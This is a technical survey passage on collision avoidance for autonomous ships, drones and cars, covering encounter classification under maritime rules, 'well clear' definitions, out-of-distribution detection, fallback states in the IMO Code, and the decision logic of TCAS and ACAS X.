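The regulations assign duties to pairs of vessels. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the regulations do not explicitly address encounters of more than two. Suppose that in the worked example a third ship, also on a collision course, approaches own ship from port. Own ship must hold its course and speed for the ship to port but turn or slow down for the ship to starboard, and it cannot do both. Rule 8 warns against a turn that creates a new close-quarters situation, but no rule ranks the two duties.

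Researchers often test collision avoidance on the Imazu problems, a set of 22 simulated encounters with one to three other ships. Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem's *CORALL* used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and now dated OpenAI language model, to classify these encounters. Every second, the model received each ship's distance, bearing, closest point of approach figures and risk score, and returned a rule number, an action and a short explanation. The ship using this system travelled at 25 knots and the others at 10, and it avoided a collision in all 22 cases.

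The result is weaker evidence of correct classification than it seems, because a starboard turn is the normal response both to a head-on meeting and to a crossing in which own ship gives way. The model could therefore misclassify the encounter and still turn the right way. Agyei and colleagues also report small distances to the other ships, from 0.1 to 0.3 nautical miles, and the shortest would satisfy the three-lengths rule only for ships up to about 60 metres long. They judged compliance from the ships' behaviour and left formal verification to future work.

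The published examples also contain errors. In one, the model classifies the encounter as head-on and requiring immediate action, although the time to the closest point of approach is minus 9 seconds, so the ships were already moving apart. In another, own ship is overtaking one vessel while a second one crosses. The model applies the crossing rule and cites a risk score of 0.65 "for second vessel", but that is the first vessel's score; the second's was 0.62. The starboard turn still worked, but someone using the explanation to check the decision would have relied on the wrong ship's score.

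Silwal and Dubey (2025), in *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, found a similar gap between avoiding collisions and following the rules. They tested ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude in five scenarios with several vessels, using prompts with different levels of detail and ten trials per condition. ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, but all three models had trouble following the regulations.

Planners without language models have produced better results on simpler problems. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. Each vessel predicted what the other would do, and in the head-on case shown in detail, each planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and expected the other to do the rest. Even if these 20 encounters were a fair sample of real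 traffic, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

None of these results is an error rate for the classification itself. *Ship Encounter Situation Recognition Based on Transformer* (Ma, 2025) comes closer, reporting that a neural network recognised encounter types more accurately than the models it was compared with. But measuring accuracy requires an agreed set of correct answers, which the regulations do not provide. A classifier that is always right under a 5° limit will be wrong about many of the same encounters under a 10° limit, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both use the same limits.

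### Drones and the "well clear" volume

Under current US rules, a small drone must yield to all other aircraft, so it rarely has to work out who has priority. It does have to classify whether another aircraft will come close enough to count as a conflict. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) defines yielding strictly, so that the aircraft with the right of way should not need to manoeuvre at all. By this standard, the drone has already failed to yield properly if either aircraft has to swerve to prevent an imminent collision.

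Pilots judge by eye whether they are "well clear" of each other, but software needs a defined volume. In *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), two aircraft stop being well clear only when they are within both the horizontal and the vertical limit, so the protected volume is a cylinder. An aircraft 50 metres to one side but 500 metres above would normally still be well clear.

The main US standard for large remotely piloted aircraft, RTCA's DO-365, adds time to the definition. En route, an aircraft is no longer well clear if another aircraft is within 450 feet (137 metres) vertically, is predicted to pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres) horizontally, and is about 35 seconds away or less. For small drones, the standards body ASTM uses distance alone, with a cylinder of 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically.

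A smaller volume inside that one defines a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 150 metres of each other horizontally and 30 metres vertically. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces these figures to a US study group in 1969, which used data on about 4,500 near misses from the previous year. The pilots had estimated the distances. The limits have worked well for crewed aviation, but it is doubtful that they suit a drone with a wingspan of a metre.

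Thresholds based only on time cause other problems. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) examines a proposal in which the task is to remain well clear from two minutes until 30 seconds before a possible collision, after which emergency avoidance takes over. Two drones flying at each other at 74 metres per second close at 148 metres per second, so the well-clear stage would begin 17.7 kilometres apart and end at 4.4, which is excessive for aircraft the size of a pigeon. Two drones hovering five metres apart have no closing speed, so a threshold based only on time would count them as safe. A workable definition therefore also needs a minimum distance.

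Some aircraft are also hard to detect in time. Many broadcast their position by a radio system called ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, but some paramotors, gliders and light aircraft do not. Callari and colleagues write that a drone can reliably detect and track such traffic only at less than a kilometre. If a drone and a light aircraft close at 65 metres per second, detection at one kilometre leaves about 15 seconds, half of the 30 seconds reserved for emergency avoidance. On these figures, a drone cannot stay well clear of an aircraft without ADS-B using only its own sensors, and has to depend on route planning and coordination to keep such encounters rare.

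The closest-point calculation is also less certain for these aircraft, because a camera measures direction accurately but distance poorly. If the estimated distance is always 20% too long, the estimated relative speed and the predicted miss distance are also 20% too high. The predicted time to the closest point is still correct, because the distance and speed errors cancel. Errors that vary are worse. If the distance error grows by 40 metres in one second, the estimated closing speed is wrong by 40 metres per second.

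### Cars: time to collision and right of way

Two cars passing in opposite lanes, each at 50 km/h, come within a couple of metres of each other, and two seconds earlier they are 56 metres apart. The ship formula would classify every such meeting as an emergency. Driving software therefore first assigns each object to a lane, then checks whether the object's predicted path will cross or join the car's own.

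For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the basic measure is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car doing 20 m/s is 30 metres behind one doing 14 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the time to collision is 5 seconds. When both cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even if they are five metres apart on a motorway, so the software also keeps a minimum following distance.

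At a junction, the software compares when each vehicle will occupy the area where their paths cross. They are in conflict if those times overlap, for example if one will be there 3 to 5 seconds from now and the other 4 to 6. Who must yield depends on lights, signs, road markings and local law, such as the rule in much of continental Europe that traffic from the right goes first at unmarked junctions. The angle between the paths is not enough alone to decide this, as it often is at sea. Even a car that measures every speed perfectly can wrongly conclude that it has priority if a branch hides a stop sign. A stored map can show the hidden sign, but it won't show temporary traffic lights at roadworks.

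The new UN rules for automated cars use a different classification. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts work on vehicle rules, covers how a system performs in nominal, critical and failure situations. Broadly, nominal situations are ordinary traffic within the operational design domain. In a critical situation, the car is working properly but something creates a sudden danger, such as a child running into the road. In a failure situation, part of the system or the vehicle has broken down.

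These categories describe how much trouble the car is in, rather than who must give way. A slower car ahead might make the situation nominal at 5 seconds to collision and critical at 1 second. A radar failure makes it a failure situation, even on an empty road. The regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers therefore have considerable room to decide where nominal ends and critical begins, but they have to justify their choice.

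### When two craft classify one encounter differently

The worst disagreement at sea happens near the 112.5° limit between crossing and overtaking. Suppose a faster ship approaches a slower one from behind, on the slower ship's starboard side, and their courses converge. If the faster ship is 115° from the slower ship's bow, it is overtaking and must give way. At 110° the ships are crossing, and the slower ship must give way because the other is on its starboard side. If the slower ship's software measures 115° and the faster ship's measures 110°, each classifies the other ship as the one that must give way, and both ships hold their course towards a collision.

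The same error does no harm on the port side, because the faster ship must give way whether it is overtaking or crossing. Professional Mariner's *Danger lurks to starboard II* also singles out the starboard side. The rule about doubt would solve the problem by requiring the faster ship to assume it is overtaking, but only if its software treats a reading of 110° as too close to the limit to trust. Otherwise, avoiding a collision depends on Rule 17 and on one ship detecting in time that the other is not turning.

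A safe pass can become a collision if only one ship's software classes the encounter as head-on. Suppose two ships are four miles apart on opposite courses at equal speed, and each has the other 7° off its starboard bow. If neither turns, they will pass starboard to starboard, half a mile apart. One ship's software has a 10° limit for head-on encounters, so it classes this one as head-on and turns the ship to starboard, across the other's path. The other ship's software has a 5° limit, so it classes the encounter as safe and holds course. A 14° turn by the first ship would put them on a collision course. A 30° turn would take it across the other's bow to pass a little over half a mile away on the other side, which is one reason Rule 8 calls for alterations large enough for the other vessel to notice.

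Crewed ships make such mistakes too. The 2025 review of decision support cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions, in which violations of the regulations were the largest contributing factor. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) tested a rule-following ship model in 2,000 simulated encounters with one other moving vessel, and collisions occurred when the other vessel did not react according to the rules. Because autonomous ships will share the sea with crewed ones, their software has to check whether the other ship is behaving as the rules require, even when it has classified the encounter correctly.

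If two cars at a junction each decide that the other has priority, both wait and lose only a few seconds. Two ships that each wait for the other to act keep moving and can still collide. A small drone usually has to assume that the other pilot has not seen it. Callari and colleagues predict the other aircraft's path by assuming that it will fly straight at constant speed. If its pilot notices the drone and turns, the prediction is wrong, but the drone in their study has already committed to a preprogrammed manoeuvre that it will not revise.

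## Recognising a situation the system was not built for

Software that sorts encounters between ships into head-on, crossing and overtaking will give one of those labels to almost anything that moves. On radar, a tug and a barge it is towing on a long cable look like two separate ships, and software with no category for a tow may plan a course between them, across the cable. An officer who noticed something odd would probably slow down and look again, but software can do that only if it can detect that its categories do not fit.

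A vehicle can face a situation it was not built for in three ways. It can meet a condition that its designers knew about and excluded from the design domain, such as heavy fog. A part such as the radar can fail, even on a clear day. Or it can meet something that may be unlike anything in its software's training data, such as a truck carrying a load of traffic lights, even in good weather with every part working. Engineers have dependable methods for detecting many faults and any breach of a limit that an instrument can measure, but unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect.

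### Checking measurable limits

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the limits of the design domain. If a drone's domain allows wind of up to 15 m/s and the measured wind is 17 m/s, the drone is outside its domain. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), the system in an automated truck that drives between depots must determine the value of each condition correctly, compare it correctly with the permitted range, and then begin the manoeuvre that reduces the risk.

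Getting accurate values for the current conditions is often the hardest part. A car measures its speed and position directly, but it usually has to estimate visibility from cameras whose view the fog obscures. It may therefore drive into weather outside its operational design domain without detecting the change. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that can still drive in such conditions but could no longer bring itself to safety. If a part then fails, it may be "a matter of luck" whether the car can stop safely.

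The same paper warns of rapid switching near a boundary. If the limit is 150 metres of visibility and fog makes visibility vary between 140 and 160, the car leaves and re-enters its design domain every few seconds. A common remedy in control engineering is to use two limits, so that the car leaves its domain below 150 metres but returns only above 200. Designers can also make the car respond in stages. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes how researchers have turned the design domain from a fixed description into an input for monitors, which can restrict what the vehicle does as it approaches a limit.

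Tesla's driver-assistance feature FSD ("Full Self-Driving") includes software that is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver, who must supervise throughout. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining this software in October 2024 and moved to a deeper engineering analysis in March 2026. The notice opening that analysis (NHTSA, 2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes NHTSA's concern that both the original software and a later update fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver appropriately. An engineering analysis is a stage of an investigation, not a finding of a defect. NHTSA's request for information to Tesla describes the conditions at issue (glare, fog and airborne dust) as relatively common.

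### Faults in the machine

Each component sends a regular signal to show that it is running, and the software treats a missing signal as a failure. The software also rejects implausible values, such as a position that jumps a kilometre in one second. These checks catch sensors that have stopped working or are wildly wrong. A sensor that is only slightly wrong passes both checks, so the software has to compare its readings with those of another sensor.

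A camera might put the car ahead at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, while radar puts it at 46 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are working and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06 metres. The actual difference of 6 metres is 2.9 times that. A difference at least that large would happen by chance in about 0.4% of comparisons, or about 130 times an hour at ten comparisons a second, so the software should react only if the disagreement lasts. A lasting disagreement between two sensors shows only that something is wrong, and the software needs a third, independent measurement to work out which of them to distrust.

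Some faults reach the perception software as strange input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives three examples: a camera that produces blurred images, a worn mounting that vibrates, and a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. In the last case, every component could pass its own health check, but the system would treat a reading of 20°C as 20°F, or about −7°C, which is plausible for a road in winter.

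### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution if it differs substantially from the examples a network was trained on. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show that this is different from being outside the design domain. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in only a few training images. A network may also fail to recognise a particular sign because of how developers tuned the network during training. A car can therefore be within every measured limit and still encounter something it cannot classify.

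A situation may differ from the training data in appearance, such as a night scene for a network trained on daytime images, or in content, such as a new kind of vehicle. Most detectors use one of four signals to recognise these differences.

The cheapest is the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

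pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 6, 1 and 0 for vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian give shares of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The detector raises an alarm when the largest share falls below a threshold. But the formula always divides 100% among the network's existing classes, so a cow can get a 99% share for vehicle because it looks even less like a cyclist or a pedestrian.

Other detectors measure distance. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, and similar images usually have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image lies from the training images, taking into account how much each feature normally varies:

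D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x contains the new image's features, μ is their average in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4, an image 4 units from the average has D = 4 if the difference is in the first feature and D = 1 if it is in the second. This method can fail when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one in shape and texture.

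Disagreement among several separately trained networks is another warning sign. If five networks estimate the chance of a pedestrian at 90%, 85%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the spread matters more than the average of 53%. But running five networks takes about five times the computing power of one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

Finally, a system can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If trained only on ordinary scenes, the autoencoder should rebuild unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Hodge and colleagues describe a version for ships, called ODDIT, in which a simulated copy of the ship predicts its next state and an autoencoder checks whether that state is unusual, so the alarm can come before the ship reaches it.

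All four can raise alarms about things that do not matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to it but irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A detector that has itself learned from data also works only in some conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors because each would need its own design domain.

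### A test on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images by their strict standard for locating the runway.

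One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the design domain. Another flagged images whose brightness, colour saturation, edges or overall complexity were extreme compared with the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values fell outside the range it had recorded for correct detections. The last column below follows from the other two.

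| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Good images rejected (% of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unusual image | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Unusual network behaviour | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the network's errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The network was wrong on 24% of the rejected images, only slightly more than the 20% expected if images were rejected at random. It was also wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. These figures slightly understate the performance of the design-domain monitor, whose job is to reject images from outside the approach path even if the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

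They then degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In the heaviest fog, the network made errors on 29.3% of images. The image monitor caught nearly all of these but also rejected almost every good image. This amounts to declaring the camera unusable, which may be right in thick fog. The image monitor did much worse with a moderate frosted-glass blur, where the network made errors on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0% of all images. In heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor of the network's behaviour, the most precise in the first test, caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. That monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise had also corrupted.

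### Vision-language models and odd scenes

None of these monitors is likely to flag a stop sign on a billboard, because the sign is familiar, the image is sharp, and only the sign's place in the scene is wrong. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, are more likely to flag it because they have learned a good deal about how things in the world normally relate to each other.

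Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, built a method called SAVANT for detecting anomalous driving scenes. A vision-language model first describes the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light separately. It then uses these descriptions and the image to judge whether anything is out of place. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, found 62% of the anomalous scenes when simply asked whether a scene was anomalous, and 90% with SAVANT. A version with optimised prompts took 17.8 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 250 metres.

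To make the method faster, the researchers used labelled scenes to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer in one step. On a test set of 1,020 real road images, half of them odd, it found 90.8% of the odd ones and classified 93.8% of all the images correctly. It took 0.08 seconds per image, which is quick enough to be useful in a car. However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and people had labelled both by correcting Gemini's labels. The result shows that a small model can learn to recognise the kinds of oddity in that collection, which is easier than recognising kinds that are not in it.

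A system can also have trouble with unusual objects from familiar categories. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) assembled 40,000 pairs, each consisting of an unusual object and its category. They found that current vision-language models did notably worse on these pairs, even when the categories were common.

### Why most alarms are false

Half of the scenes in the SAVANT test were odd, whereas on a real road hardly any are. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is truly novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes there are 100 novel ones, of which the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

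95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

A car that assesses one scene per second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm roughly every three hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

In the test, 97% of the small model's alarms were correct, and its results imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. If 1 scene in 10,000 were novel, about one in 350 of its alarms would be correct.

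Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Two detectors like the one in the example would both raise a false alarm on 1 ordinary scene in 10,000 and would both catch 90% of the novel ones, so 47% of their joint alarms would be correct. In practice, the same strange shadow may well trigger a false alarm in both.

### How the ship Code grades trouble

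Under IMO's voluntary Code for autonomous ships, every autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. For the ship as a whole, the Code sets out successive levels, from degraded states to fallback states and then contingency plans.

| Step | The ship's condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, nothing degraded | Inside its operational envelope, with every system inside its design domain | Clear weather, all equipment working |
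| Degraded state | Still inside its envelope, although a system is outside its domain | Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar still works |
| Fallback state | In a predefined state because it cannot stay inside its envelope | The radar fails too, and the ship holds its position away from traffic |
| Contingency plan | Beyond any fallback state | The engine then stops, and the ship drifts towards the shore |

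IMO counts a degraded ship as in normal operation as long as it stays inside the envelope. This is sensible, since a ship that abandoned its voyage whenever one camera failed would be of little use. But designers then have to work out in advance which losses the ship can tolerate, and the envelope must cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. Ten systems that can each work or fail give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations with at least one failure. IMO also asks designers to consider single events that affect several systems at once, such as fog, which can affect both cameras and lidar.

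Because a design domain includes the state of the equipment, the same check covers both fog and equipment faults. The Code's examples of external limits are geographical boundaries, wind speed and wave height, all of which instruments can measure. If a network confidently misclassifies a tow, the error breaches none of these limits, and the ship would appear to be operating normally while heading for the towing cable.

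### Instructions for events nobody foresaw

The Code's fallback states are for failures and conditions that designers identified in advance. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers cannot identify them all. People will invent new objects after a vehicle goes on sale, and some buyers will use it in places its developers never considered. Developers also leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and cannot test every combination of the events they do include. Attackers also look for situations the developers missed.

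They conclude that a system also needs general, abstract instructions, such as to slow down when it cannot understand what is happening, or to get away when it senses danger. Designers would separately define which sensor data count as danger or as a situation the system does not understand, and what each response means for a particular machine. Slowing down might mean a lower speed for a car on a motorway and an immediate stop for a delivery robot in a factory. The system should also be able to ask for help, copy what others are doing, and investigate, for example by nudging a box to find out whether it is empty.

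A simpler policy is to stop whenever the system does not understand something. Engineers can test a stop thoroughly, and the system does not have to work out what it is facing. The policy fails in Marron and colleagues' main example, the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when drivers who saw the wave made U-turns and drove away. A car that stopped because it could not classify the wave would have stayed in its path. Stopping also does not always work for a drone in the air or a ship in a current.

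The tsunami alarm was real, but the detector in the earlier example produces about 105 false alarms for every correct one. Responding to its alarms is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a correct alarm is more than about 105 times the harm of responding to a false one. Slowing down slightly for a few seconds probably meets this condition. An emergency stop in a motorway lane may not, because other cars can hit the stationary one from behind, and a U-turn almost certainly does not. This ratio therefore supports the rule about slowing down much more strongly than the rule about getting away, and it is also a reason against automatic stops.

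Other drivers' behaviour can provide further evidence of danger. Marron and colleagues suggest that some of the Japanese drivers never saw the wave and were reacting to the cars turning round in front of them. If a driver is 1,000 times as likely to see this in real danger as in a false alarm, seeing it raises the probability of danger from 0.94% to about 90%, and a U-turn becomes reasonable. But copying others can also mislead. Marron and colleagues propose that a car in an empty lane beside a long queue should join the queue, since its own lane is probably blocked, but the queue may be for a motorway exit.

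A deeper weakness of the abstract rules is that something has to trigger them. If the software classifies a cow as a vehicle with 99% confidence, it never triggers the rule for unrecognised situations. Marron and colleagues propose that a system should monitor the results of its own actions, which partly avoids this problem. A car that slows less than expected when it brakes can infer a problem with the road or the brakes, even if its cameras have not recognised ice.

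Marron and colleagues based their principles on discussions with scientists and professionals and on a student workshop, and illustrated them with examples rather than experiments. Researchers have since begun to build such systems. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose AI models to devise a new fallback plan for a robot while it is operating. FORTRESS treats a plan as safe if it avoids known failure states, so it offers little protection against dangers nobody has listed.

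## Choosing a response and checking it before acting

After a ship's software correctly classifies an encounter as a crossing in which the ship must give way, it still has to choose a manoeuvre. The ship could turn 30° or 60° to starboard, slow down, or do both, and it could act now or in two minutes. Software makes this kind of choice in four main ways, and many vehicles combine them.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failures |
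|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Categories and yes-or-no facts, such as "crossing" or "too close" | A manoeuvre or a change of mode | Situations that no rule covers; rules that conflict |
| Trajectory search | List of objects, map, goal and a formula for cost | A path, with a speed at each point | Badly chosen costs; wrong predictions; too many paths to examine |
| Precomputed table | A few numbers that describe the encounter | The expected cost of each possible action | Assumptions that do not hold; tables too large for the aircraft |
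| Learned policy | Sensor data, sometimes with text | A path, or steering and braking commands | Rare situations; errors that are hard to trace |

### Hand-written rules

A state machine is a list of modes with conditions for moving between them. A delivery drone might have four modes: cruise, avoid, return and land. It switches from cruise to avoid when another aircraft comes within one kilometre, back to cruise after ten seconds without traffic, and from cruise to return when its battery is low. Engineers can check every transition before the first flight, and after an incident they can look up which condition made the drone turn.

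The rules become harder to check as they multiply. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a million (2²⁰) ways, and the engineers will have thought about only a few of them. Even this small example has no rule for a battery that runs low while the drone is avoiding an aircraft.

*A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, describes a system that translates sensor readings into statements that rules can use, such as turning a measured distance into "tooclose". A program called a rational agent then selects one of its available plans, based on its goals and the statements it currently treats as true, and can give the reason for its choice. In one example, a robot arm repeatedly fails to grasp an object. The agent traces the failures to a noisy camera, switches to two less precise ones, and checks whether its goals are still achievable. The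 agent has no built-in way to learn from experience, so it will keep choosing a poor plan unless its rules or another part of the system lead it to a better one.

The most widely used rule-based system for avoiding collisions is probably TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which has recommended climbs and descents to airline pilots since the 1990s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS assumes both aircraft will keep their present velocity, and considers a warning if the time to the closest point of approach and the predicted miss distance are both below set limits. It then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. Finally, it looks for the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that achieves the required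 separation. If the requirement is 400 feet and levelling off would give less, TCAS might recommend a descent at 1,500 feet per minute rather than one at 2,500.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply. But its fixed assumptions can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. The logic also produced more unnecessary alerts as air traffic increased. Engineers found this hard to correct because changing one threshold could affect the collision risk in seemingly unrelated encounters.

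### Searching for the cheapest trajectory

Engineers can define which outcomes are bad and let software search for the path that best avoids them, instead of writing a response for each situation. According to Pinto's *An Open and Modular Architecture for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, a planner needs the current state, a goal, the available actions with their effects, and a model of the surroundings. The planner predicts where each candidate path would lead, adds up penalties for danger, discomfort and delay, and picks the path with the lowest total.

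Suppose a car detects an object in its lane that is 97% likely to be an empty bag and 3% likely to be solid. The engineers have set a penalty of 1,000 for hitting a solid object, 20 for braking hard, because the car behind might run into it, and zero for driving over an empty bag. The expected penalty for driving on is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, which is more than 20, so the car brakes. If the probability of a bag were 99%, the expected penalty would be only 10, and the car would drive on. A planner that received only the label "bag" would drive on in both cases.

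The car's choice depends as much on the costs assigned to each outcome as on the sensors. If the engineers had set the cost of braking at 40, the car would have driven on at 97% too. They can estimate how often hard braking causes a rear-end collision, but weighing a likely minor injury against an unlikely death is a value judgement that they have to build into the car in advance.

The number of possible paths is another problem. If a planner considers five accelerations and three steering angles every half second, five seconds of driving offers 15¹⁰ paths, or about 577 billion. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reduce the number by searching over instructions like those a driving teacher gives, such as to follow the car in front or overtake the one on the left. Their planner, designed at the driving-technology company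 Mobileye, never examines more than 10,000 trajectories at a time, however far ahead it plans. But it may miss an unusual escape manoeuvre that none of the instructions describes.

A search also relies on predictions of what others will do. If the planner treats those predictions as fixed, it may never find a gap in dense traffic, even though other drivers would make room for a car that began to merge.

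### Tables computed in advance

Searching for a response takes time, and an aircraft on a collision course may have little. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the successor to TCAS, therefore relies on calculations that its developers complete before takeoff. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu) and small drones (sXu), and one then in development for helicopters and air taxis (Xr).

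The developers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, costs and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The expected cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c(a) is the immediate cost of the action, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there. The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft would meet, when the cost of each state is known, and works backwards one step at a time.

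In a simple example, a drone and another aircraft are approaching each other at the same altitude. In each ten-second step, the chance that they stay at the same altitude is 50% if the drone does nothing and 10% if it climbs. Once their altitudes differ, they remain different. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step of climbing carries a penalty of 10.

| Steps left | Cost of waiting | Cost of climbing | Better action |
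|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110 | Climb |
| 2 | 0.5 × 110 = 55 | 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 21 | Climb |
| 3 | 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 | 10 + 0.1 × 21 = 12.1 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.5 × 10.5 = 5.25 | 10 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 11.05 | Wait |

The drone should therefore wait until 20 seconds before the possible collision and then climb. This rule follows from the penalties and probabilities rather than being written by a person, and it would change if they changed. Katz and colleagues show a similar pattern in a simplified version of ACAS X. When two aircraft in level flight are at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, it is better to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. The simplified version also gives no alert in the last moments before an unavoidable collision, because an alert carries a penalty and would no longer help.

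In flight, the system looks up the cost of each action and picks the action with the lowest. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each action's cost over all the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability. Suppose two steps are left and there is a 70% chance the aircraft are at the same altitude. Waiting then costs 0.7 × 55 = 38.5 and climbing costs 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 10 = 17.7, so the drone climbs. If the chance is only 20%, waiting costs 11 and climbing costs 12.2, so the drone waits. TCAS works from a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position, so it cannot distinguish between these two cases.

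The real tables are much larger. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the horizontal tables for large drones. The state consists of the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Dividing each of the six measurements into 10 to 41 steps gives 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12, or nearly 90 million, combinations. With one table for each previous advisory and five costs per combination, the tables hold about 2.2 billion numbers.

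If both aircraft have TCAS or ACAS X, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction such as "Do Not Climb". This prevents a deadlock like the one that occurs when two ships each wait for the other to act. With several intruders, ACAS X rates each action by its worst expected result against any of them, then picks the action with the best rating. An aircraft with intruders equally close on its left and right may therefore fly straight on.

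The tables take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for a drone's computer, so researchers have trained small neural networks to imitate them. Boniol and colleagues checked five of the 45 networks in one widely used set against the original tables. The networks gave the same advisory as the tables in 92% to 99% of states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of states that needed one. Average accuracy can still be high, because if 95% of states needed no manoeuvre, a network that matched the tables in 97% of those and 63% of the others would score 95% overall. Not every mismatch would be dangerous, since the comparison counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as an error.

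Boniol and colleagues instead propose decision diagrams, which test the state with a series of yes-or-no questions and merge branches that lead to the same answers. They reduced one table of nearly 90 million states to a diagram with about 484,000 nodes that gives the same advisory in every state. However, the diagrams keep only the best advisory and discard the costs. ACAS X averages those costs when the aircraft's state is uncertain, so the diagrams can't reproduce that step.

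### Learned policies

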